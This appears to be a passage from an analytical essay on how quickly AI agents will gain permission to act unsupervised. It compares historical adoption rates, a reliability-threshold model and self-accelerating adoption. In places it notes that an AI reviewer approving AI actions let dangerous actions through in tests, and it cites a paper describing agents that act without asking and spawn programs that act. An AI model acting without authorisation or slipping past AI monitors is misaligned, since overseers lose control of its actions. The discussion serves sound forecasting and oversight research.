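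Forecasts of AI ability have done badly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, using METR's measure. METR's latest time horizon is 27 hours at 50% success. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of that, it is about 5.4 hours and would pass eight hours early in 2027 at the current doubling time. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but the forecast is probably off by several years.

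#### Correcting an old rate

A forecaster could speed up an old rate instead of choosing between old and new ones. Anthropic (2025) says that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five, which is 2.5 times as fast. *Toward a new AI winter?* cites a study of one American university in which AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. Dividing 16.5 years by these factors gives about seven years and puts the halfway date for renewals in 2030. But both factors describe people trying a tool, and trying a tool doesn't require anyone to accept responsibility for what it does unsupervised.

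*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) is more systematic. It predicts the level of adoption separately from its movement over time, and relates consumers' ratings of 65 technologies to how many people own them. A similar study of permission would rate dozens of functions by how easily people can check and undo their actions, then predict the ceiling for a new function. Historians would first have to collect the cases.

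#### Ceilings that move

Two other models cast doubt on the fixed ceiling of 30%. In the model by Alpay and Alpay, the ceiling equals the share of tasks on which the agent does more good than harm. Leaving out the costs of time and friction, an agent takes over a task when

R × v > (1 − R) × C,

where R is its chance of success, v the value of success and C the cost of failure. At 99% reliability, the agent takes over tasks in which a failure costs up to 99 times what a success is worth. At 99.9%, the limit is 999 times. The ceiling would therefore rise as agents improve, even if no law changed.

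*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of electricity and computing, where new abilities raised the ceiling before the previous wave of adoption had finished. A single logistic curve is therefore too low, so the model uses three overlapping curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous systems.

Decades of better radars and computers barely widened the uses in which forces let automatic weapons fire alone, so it may be wrong to assume that greater reliability brings more autonomy. Reliability has that effect only if the people who set the limits base them on error rates. For some uses, including attacks on people, many of them object to the machine making the choice at all.

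### If the technology speeds its own adoption

There is a good argument for discarding the military class altogether, because every rate in it comes from a technology, such as the guided bomb, that did nothing to help itself spread. AI agents can help themselves spread because they write software, including the software that connects agents to a company's systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up later adoption, so that past lags become a poor guide.

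*Detecting Shadow AI* divides the process into three steps. Agents make new tools cheaper to create, act without asking, and create programs that also act. If each program leads on average to more than one other, the number of programs grows exponentially until it reaches a limit such as computing budgets or people's attention. The paper documents the first two steps but calls the third plausible and unmeasured.

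If the military rate of 0.266 in the earlier calculation doubled every year, the rates over three years would add up to 2.69 instead of 0.80, and the share would rise from 10% to 62% instead of 20%. The doubling is an invented figure, but with any steady acceleration, a constant-rate forecast falls further behind each year.

The argument also applies to permission, the part of the delay that looked most likely to carry over. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code is an AI model, so in this case AI took over the work of approving AI actions. No weapon function reduced the work of supervising it in that way.

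Some parts of the delay do not get shorter as the technology becomes more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that institutional friction, the work of integrating systems, and cost may slow adoption even if abilities advance rapidly. Regulatory approval and liability could also slow it. Suppose a function took 30 years to reach routine use, with 12 spent on building, 10 on buying and 8 on getting permission. If AI made building and buying ten times faster but did not speed up permission, the total would fall to about ten years, with nearly four fifths of that spent on permission.

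A hospital could let one model approve another's prescriptions, but it would need a reason to trust the reviewer, and the automatic reviewer for code let some dangerous actions through in tests. A court would also still hold someone responsible if a patient died. The reply is therefore strong for prescriptions but weak for code, where the delay has already shrunk sharply.

The two sides disagree about whether permission in high-stakes settings will also speed up, and data could soon show which is right. Suppose that agents now issue 0.1% of all American prescription renewals without individual approval. By the end of 2028, that share would be about 0.2% at the military rate and about 7% at the two-year rate.
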